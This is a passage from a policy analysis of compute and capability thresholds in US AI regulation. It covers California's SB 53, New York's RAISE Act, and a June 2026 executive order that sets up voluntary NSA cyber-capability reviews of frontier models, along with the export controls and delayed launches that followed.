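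SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts fine-tuning and other later changes to a model, which BIS had left partly unresolved. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company that passed the compute threshold would have lighter obligations. New York's legislature first combined 10^26 with a cost test like SB 1047's in the RAISE Act, and amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, but ARI's survey doesn't give any of the states' thresholds, so it doesn't show whether Illinois adopted 10^26 too.

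These laws' use of 10^26 shows that the number was convenient, but it is little evidence that the number was the right threshold. Developers already knew it, and a state that chose a different one would have made them track two thresholds.

The biological threshold seems to have disappeared from legislation. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so a protein model could exceed even 10^26 operations and still fall outside it. The European Commission's guidelines use the figure of 10^23 for a purpose unrelated to biology, as a rough sign that a model producing language, images or video is general enough to fall under the EU's rules. The cluster threshold has no known successor after SB 1047.

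### The June 2026 order

Trump issued a new AI order on 2 June 2026 that contains no compute threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests to decide when a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

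The new order was prompted by new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. This helps explain the choice of test, because officials were worried about an ability they could test directly, and a compute threshold would have found it only indirectly. No official is known to have given this as the reason for leaving compute out.

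The reasons for making the review voluntary are better documented. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) relayed reports that Trump had heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), the earlier draft had a 90-day review, and Trump withdrew it over concerns that the review would hurt American companies competing with China. The signed text also criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and blames the previous administration for it.

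Nguyen thought defining a covered model was the hardest part of the order to carry out. A model that looks ordinary when tested alone may become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. If the NSA defines the term too narrowly, dangerous models will escape review, and if it defines the term too broadly, the few qualified reviewers will have more models than they can handle.

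A capability threshold that is right at first can become too broad within months. If the NSA covers any model that can break through the defences in common use today, then as models improve, every new leading model will pass that test, followed by cheaper ones, and the label will no longer distinguish unusual models. Public tests already show how fast this can happen. The Next Web (2026) quoted a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months", and reported that the co-founder of a security company said his AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. The NSA can make its tests harder, and better defences would also raise the standard, but someone has to keep updating the threshold, as with one based on compute.

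A developer also can't run a hacking test on a model that doesn't exist yet, so companies lose the advance warning that the 10^26 threshold gave them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face a review. A screen based on computing power would bring back the compute threshold as a first filter, which is how its defenders always saw it.

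In practice the voluntary scheme has reached further than Biden's compulsory one, under which officials could only ask for reports. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know, among other things, which models it covered.
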